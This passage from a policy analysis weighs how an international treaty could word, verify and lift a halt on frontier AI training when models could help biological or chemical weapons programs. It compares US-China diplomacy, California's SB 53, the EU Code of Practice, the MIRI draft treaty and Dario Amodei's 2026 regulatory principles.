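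Optimists also argue that a country loses much less by halting if its rival halts too. A company that pauses alone falls further behind every week, while two countries that stop together keep roughly their relative positions and lose mainly the benefits of better models. In the invented example, this is why continuing is worth only 10 against an honest rival and 20 against a cheating one. Reciprocity makes compliance easier only for a government that believes the other side has stopped, so it can't replace verification.

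These arguments make the halt look more achievable than the comparison with biological laboratories suggests, but they give much less reason to think the test and the report are achievable. The Krasnoyarsk radar's location broke the rules, so no one had to assess a secret capability to establish the violation. Under the example clause, training runs in a data center are legal until someone announces a finding that the trigger was met.

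### Do members need to protect their models from one another?

If the parties did halt, someone would still have to protect the model that met the trigger. For models that automate research, Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Actors inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", which would make the model easier to protect. The policy's recommendation for novel chemical and biological weapons also bases the level of security on attackers outside any credible regime.

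The premise has practical appeal because members that trust one another could concentrate on keeping out criminals, terrorists and outside states. If every member also had to hold off every other member's spies, they would need protection that nobody can yet provide. RAND's highest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, and Anthropic quotes RAND's view that reaching it is "currently not possible".

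It is also reasonable if the main danger is that a thief will run a stolen model without safeguards, because a company that enforces the same safeguards as the victim would not do that. Such a company might still steal for commercial reasons, but the theft would do less harm to everyone else.

For uplift to state programs, the premise fails unless "credible" sets a very high standard. The most worrying member would be a government with a secret weapons program. It could follow every rule on AI training and safeguards while its weapons scientists used a stolen model, so its membership would show only that it had made another promise. A regime that could reliably inspect its members' weapons laboratories would meet the standard, but the BWC has no such inspections, and a halt agreement could not count on creating them.

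Even an honest member with legitimate access to another country's model might be a risk, because a third state could steal the model from it if its security were weaker than that country's. The parties to a halt agreement about state programs would therefore have to treat one another as possible thieves, at least for any model that had met the trigger, and accept that their protection might fail against the most capable intelligence services.

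### How willing are the United States and China?

The US-China talks of 2026 are the best available evidence of whether the two leading AI powers might accept such an arrangement. The talks began with the danger from non-state actors. After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from them, and on May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The official Chinese announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, took this as a sign that the two countries could discuss a wider range of safety issues.

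By September some leading American AI executives were calling for a slower pace, and the American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Trump administration ruled it out because of the race with China, though Bessent was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks". China's foreign ministry objected to the companies' calls and warned against "fear-mongering". Each government might have been more interested in a slowdown that bound the other, but neither publicly asked for one.

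The agreements since then have been about talking and warning. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September summit produced the dialogue, the incident channel and a promise to speed up work on communications in a military crisis. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest the two governments' public discussions have come to the first step of the halt clause. They could exchange methods for testing a model's hacking skills or its usefulness to novices without revealing much about their own weapons knowledge, but they would probably share tests of uplift to a state program last.

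The United States and China kept competing throughout. On November 16, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent had said in May that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to a Reuters story carried by The Daily Signal. If he is right, China might lose interest in limits as it catches up, while the United States has little desire for them as long as it stays ahead.

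The Shenzhen meeting produced warmer language about cooperation on AI than any earlier meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump said afterward that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Yet on the same trip he called AI "almost completely good", and he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it, VOA reports. A treaty that could stop American companies from training their models would be hard to reconcile with that position.

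Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions is the closest they have come to a shared limit on how their own governments use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise was also fairly easy to make, since few generals want to give up command to a machine. A halt would require both countries to give up far more, and it would achieve little without the monitoring they have left out so far.

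Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15 and are expected to discuss AI regulation, among other topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German article for investors. They could plausibly agree there on more detailed rules for the incident channel or to exchange testing methods. A mutual promise to halt training would reverse what both governments said in September.

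## How could a trigger be worded for an agreement among states?

The wording of a halt trigger affects what a government admits when it reports that the trigger has been met, and what it gains by not reporting. Drafters have at least five options. They could name state weapons programs, name only non-state actors, or describe a dangerous capability without specifying who might use it. They could also forbid help to weapons programs without requiring a halt, or limit the training of powerful models in general without mentioning weapons.

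Four questions help to compare these designs:

- Can a party report a crossing without implying that someone has broken a weapons treaty?
- Can the parties test for a crossing without spreading weapons knowledge?
- Does the clause cover the danger from states?
- Does it avoid rewarding a party that hides what it knows?

### Red lines, laws and a draft treaty

In March 2024, experts from China and the West agreed on a list of red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that would give "actors" substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or that would breach the BWC or the CWC. The word "actors" includes governments, and the reference to the treaties suggests that the statement covers them, because only states are parties to the treaties.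 According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the experts presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about it.

The statement does not explicitly order a halt to training. But a developer that trains a system of the forbidden kind has already crossed the line, and the scientists expected enforcement to prevent development as well as deployment. They wanted governments to register large training runs, and they wanted access to world markets to depend on an international audit of each country's rules.

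The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter from September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Its signatories included ten Nobel laureates and eight former heads of state and ministers. They warned of engineered pandemics but left governments to define the red lines. They asked for "robust enforcement mechanisms", in a passage quoted in CoinGeek's *china pushes global action on ai lethal autonomous weapons*, without saying whether these should include a halt.

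California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is binding but milder. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. These risks include a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition applies no matter who receives the assistance, but the law exempts lawful activity by the federal government. That exemption should not protect an offensive biological program, which would be unlawful, but it could cover classified defensive work.

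SB 53 does not require anyone to stop training, and it largely lets developers set their own thresholds. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for the law and kept another "for real". Anthropic does handle the law's definitions in separate compliance documents, according to its policy. A company can have good reasons for this, but a treaty that let each government write its own test would allow governments to do the same.

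The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to a halt. Its weapons wording covers models that make it much easier for "malicious actors" to develop or use such weapons, or that make an attack much more harmful. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company makes the first judgment about its own model. The code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

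The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI, built its 2025 draft treaty around a halt to large training runs. The treaty would forbid runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. By outside estimates, that is more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 but much less than it used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under monitoring. These limits would apply whether or not the model could help anyone make a weapon.

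| Text | Whose weapons work does it cover? | Is it binding? | Does it halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IDAIS red lines** | Any actor's | No | By implication, with no procedure |
| **Global Call** | Left to governments | No | Not specified |
| **SB 53** | Anyone's, except lawful federal activity | Yes, for large developers | No |
| **EU Code of Practice** | That of "malicious actors" | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
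| **MIRI draft** | No weapons trigger | No | Yes, above a computing limit |

None of the five texts mentions state weapons programs. The two with legal force apply to companies, so neither requires a government to halt AI training because of a finding in another country.

### Naming state programs

The first design is the example clause with one repair.

> **Illustration.** Each party shall halt the training of frontier AI models under its jurisdiction when any party's model could substantially help a state biological or chemical weapons program, whether or not such a program exists.

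The last phrase reduces the problem of implied breach but doesn't remove it, since rivals will still ask how the testers knew what a weapons program needs. Of the five designs, this one covers the danger from states most fully. A model would trigger it even if it only helped a government make a known weapon faster.

The main weakness of an uplift trigger is that a good test requires secret knowledge of what weapons scientists lack, and the government that runs the test can keep the result to itself. Supporters could answer that testers should use a weapons program that has been shut down as the baseline. UN inspectors documented Iraq's program well enough to describe the size and training of its staff and where they struggled, so the parties could agree on a profile based on it without singling out any current government.

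This would make the test less arbitrary, but a profile from 1990 is weak evidence about a modern laboratory, and the questions would still contain dangerous details. It also would not stop a government from hiding the result.

### Naming only non-state actors

> **Illustration.** Each party shall halt the training of frontier AI models under its jurisdiction when any party's model, tested without its safeguards, could substantially help a non-state actor make or use a biological or chemical weapon.

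The ministers at Seoul used similar language about non-state actors but did not tie it to a halt. This design is the easiest for states to accept because reporting that a model has crossed the threshold implies nothing about any government's laboratories. Testers can recruit novices and give them harmless tasks, and other countries can repeat the experiment on any model whose weights are public. That makes results for those models harder to hide, but a government could still conceal what it knew about an unreleased model.

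The design leaves out programs like the Soviet Union's, which is a serious omission in a treaty between governments. Supporters can reply that a novice test would give early warning, because most models will help amateurs before they help experts. That order is plausible for a model that mainly explains existing knowledge, but less plausible for one whose advice only a trained scientist could use, which is the kind of model that would help a state program most.

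The words "without its safeguards" keep a developer from avoiding the halt simply by adding filters.

### Describing the capability

The trigger could read: "Each party shall halt the training of frontier AI models under its jurisdiction when any party's model can replace the rare specialists whom a trained team would otherwise need to develop a new mass-casualty biological or chemical weapon."

This trigger borrows from Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons. It is actor-neutral because the trained team could work for a terrorist group, a company or a ministry. A government reporting that its model has met the trigger describes the model without saying who has a weapons program.

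Testers could use harmless stand-ins for part of the weapons work, as Anthropic did when it gave expert teams a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Stand-ins wouldn't show whether the model could help with every stage of developing a weapon, but the parties could exchange them more safely than real weapons problems.

The wording covers one important danger from states, that a model helps a weapons program overcome a shortage of experts. It does not cover a model that speeds up production of an old weapon. Drafters could add that case, but the test would then require more of the knowledge that governments want to keep secret.

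Skeptics will point out that "replace" is too vague for rivals to enforce. Anthropic found that one of its models could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but had not crossed this threshold, and two governments could easily disagree about such a result. Anthropic also writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

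The best way to deal with hidden results is to put the burden of proof on the party that wants to keep training. IDAIS wanted developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the red lines. Similarly, a treaty could let a party train its next model only after independent experts accepted evidence that its current one was below the threshold. A party that hid its results would then not have permission to continue, though it could still falsify them.

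Requiring proof that a model is below the threshold would stop much more training than requiring proof that it is above. Suppose 40 percent of tests clearly place a model below the threshold, 10 percent clearly place it above, and the other half are ambiguous. The first rule would halt training after 60 percent of tests, and the second after 10 percent. Governments that want to continue training would push for the second rule, and their rivals might suspect that they expected a bad result.

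### Banning assistance without a halt

> **Illustration.** No party shall use a frontier AI model in a biological or chemical weapons program, or knowingly let another state do so. Each party shall restrict access to such models and protect their weights from theft.

A trigger based on assistance to other states' weapons programs would be closest to law that already binds nearly every government. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid such assistance, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires controls on sensitive exports. The agreement would add an explicit duty to protect AI models, with a security standard that inspectors could check.

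The design does fairly well on three of the four questions. The parties could protect all frontier models by default, so they would need no weapons test. A government could refuse to serve a suspicious foreign laboratory without publicly accusing its owner of a breach, as Australia Group members have done with other technology for decades. Because training continues either way, a government has less reason to hide that its model is dangerous, although it would still hide its own weapons program.

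But controls on foreign access won't stop a government that builds or controls a model from giving it to its own weapons scientists. Supporters of access controls might answer that a halt wouldn't reliably stop that government either, because it would lie about the test. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a halt to expose cheats, but a weaker reply to the argument that a halt keeps countries that do comply from building more capable models, which spies or a later government might misuse.

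The design would also restrict publication of model weights, because a party can't control access to a model whose weights anyone can download. Companies in China and the United States publish the weights of many strong models, and both governments would face opposition from these companies.

### Limiting training itself

> **Illustration.** No party shall permit a training run that uses more computing than the parties have agreed.

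This wording involves no accusation, and inspectors can apply it without knowing anything about weapons. They need to count chips and find out what the chips are being used for, which is difficult but doesn't require secrets about anthrax or nerve agents. A computing limit also leaves a cheat with only the training run to hide. In the invented example about detection, hiding a training run was not worthwhile, although hiding a test result was.

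The limit would also restrain states, because no weapons program could use a large model that was never built. It wouldn't affect existing models, and it might not cover specialized ones. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each unit of data. A biology model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2 trillion units of genetic sequence, would need about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly a twelfth of the MIRI limit. A state could therefore train it legally, though under monitoring.

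A fixed limit on computing also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run at the limit three years from now would match one 27 times as large today. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research that would make training more efficient, so inspectors would have to visit laboratories and offices as well as data centers.

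The usual objection to a general limit is that it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, so governments worried only about weapons would have to accept a much broader policy. Supporters reply that they also worry about losing control of AI, so they see the breadth as an advantage. That reply isn't enough for a negotiator whose only concern is weapons. Even so, a crude limit that inspectors can verify may be more useful to that negotiator than a precise trigger that only the model's owner can assess.

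Drafters could base the trigger on a measure of general ability instead of computing power. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, OpenAI has proposed one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a test would reveal no weapons knowledge, but a government could keep the score secret and would again be tempted to hide a result.

Existing laws already combine some of these approaches. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risks. The amount of computing determines which models are scrutinized, and developers' obligations then depend on the danger a model poses. A treaty could similarly require parties to get permission to train models above a certain size, and use an actor-neutral test to decide whether to grant it.

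| Design | Avoids implying a breach? | Safe to test? | Covers states? | Avoids rewarding concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State programs** | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| **Non-state actors** | Yes | For novices, but hardly for skilled groups | No | Partly, for models with public weights |
| **Capability alone** | Mostly | Partly, with stand-ins | Partly | Only if permission requires evidence |
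| **Assistance ban** | Mostly | Yes | Foreign states, but hardly the developer's own | Mostly |
| **Computing limit** | Yes | Yes | New large models only | Mostly |

### One model under all five clauses

Suppose a company has trained a model using 10^26 operations and wants to start on a larger successor. A well-funded team of recent PhDs could use the model in place of a leading specialist to design a new mass-casualty weapon. Novices do no better with the model than with the internet.

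| Design | Does the clause halt training of the successor? |
|---|---|
| **State programs** | Yes, if the model's owner reports the result |
| **Non-state actors** | No, if testers use novices; possibly, if they imagine a skilled terrorist group |
| **Capability alone** | Yes, if the owner reports the result or needs permission to continue |
| **Assistance ban** | No, but the company must protect the model and restrict access |
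| **Computing limit** | Yes, at the MIRI level, which would have stopped this model too |

The clause about non-state actors is ambiguous about skill, because the term covers a terrorist group with trained scientists as well as novices. A model that helps only such a group might meet the trigger as written, but a government that ran only the usual novice experiments would find no uplift. If drafters choose this design, they should specify how skilled the non-state actor is.

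The result under the computing limit depends on where the limit is set. A limit of 10^28 operations would let the company train a successor ten times larger, however useful it was to a weapons team.

Under SB 53, the company would have to explain how it managed the risk. Under the EU code, it could continue only if it judged the risk acceptable. It might reason that few experts want to make such a weapon and that its filters would stop those who do, but neither point is much evidence about the risk from a government that could take the weights.

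### What did Amodei propose in November 2026?

Dario Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026, contains the most prominent recent proposal for a legal power to stop training. Amodei wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. His proposal is for national law, but he also wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

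The second principle would give regulators the strongest powers. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, according to Diario TI. If the testers found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block a model's release, its internal use or its training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures.

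The fifth principle, which ties capability thresholds to matching safeguards, resembles the third design. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing and suggests that a qualified agency, such as CAISI, set the thresholds, but he doesn't say what they should be.

In his November essay, Amodei gives building a biological weapon as an example of misuse that depends on a developer's safeguards. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote of "cyberattacks and bioterrorism", which suggests that he was thinking mainly of non-state actors. He discusses states in the November essay chiefly as rivals in building powerful AI.

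Neither Diario TI nor Mynavi News reports that the five principles include a threshold for uplift to a state weapons program. An agency could still treat such uplift as a national security risk and block training because of it. It would probably act faster if the model was likely to help a foreign program than if its own country's defense ministry wanted the model.

According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei argued that voluntary promises are not enough because one careless company could endanger the public. The same reasoning applies to countries, but Amodei rejects a pause. thezvi reads him as objecting to an American pause that China did not join, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included all relevant parties. An agreement among states would be such a pause, so his answer would help show whether the industry might accept one.

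### When could training resume?

The example clause halts training when a model "could substantially help" a weapons program, and that condition never goes away. The model keeps its capabilities, and even if its developer deletes the weights, stolen copies may exist, users may have kept its answers, and its engineers still know how to build another. The first three designs, read literally, would make the halt permanent. A treaty therefore needs a condition for ending a halt that doesn't depend on the trigger being reversed.

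**A fixed period** is the simplest rule to verify. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. These periods give researchers time to examine a new model, and Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will still use models for security and safety research during its wait, once it has cleared them for internal use. But the model would be just as useful to a weapons program after the wait, so a fixed period helps only if someone uses the time to build protections.

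Alternatively, the parties could resume training once they had adequate safeguards. Anthropic has applied a rule of this type to itself by making the January start of its next training run depend on progress in security and alignment. For uplift to novices, the condition could be that filters withstand a set number of expert attacks. For uplift to states, it would have to be security against the best intelligence services, which RAND considers out of reach for now. Requiring that level of security could halt training for years, but if the parties settled for less, they would have to acknowledge that some governments could probably still steal the model.

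Governments could also try to make the weapon less harmful. Better vaccines, faster detection and stocks of protective equipment would reduce what an attacker could achieve with the same uplift. Some of these measures are easy to inspect, unlike state uplift, because officials can count masks and time how long a laboratory takes to identify a new disease. Governments would find it much harder to agree on how much defense offsets a given model's uplift, particularly for a weapon nobody has seen.

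A fourth condition would let a party resume training if it showed that its next model would add little to the help already available, for instance because the developer had left dangerous biology out of the training data. The designers of the bacteriophage models excluded data on viruses that infect people. This approach suits a specialized model better than a general one, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. The party would also have to let someone inspect that data, which companies guard closely.

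Whichever condition the states choose, someone has to decide whether a state has met it. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonize their standards of evidence. The United States and China would have to find experts they both trust or decide for themselves.

With only two parties, neither can outvote the other, so the default applies whenever they disagree. If the halt continues until both agree to lift it, the country with the best existing model could block resumption and keep its lead. If the halt expires unless both agree to extend it, either country can end it by waiting. A compromise would be a short initial halt that expires automatically, followed by a longer one if independent experts find that the agreed safeguards are missing. This would still work only if the experts had access to the model and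 both governments accepted findings they disliked.
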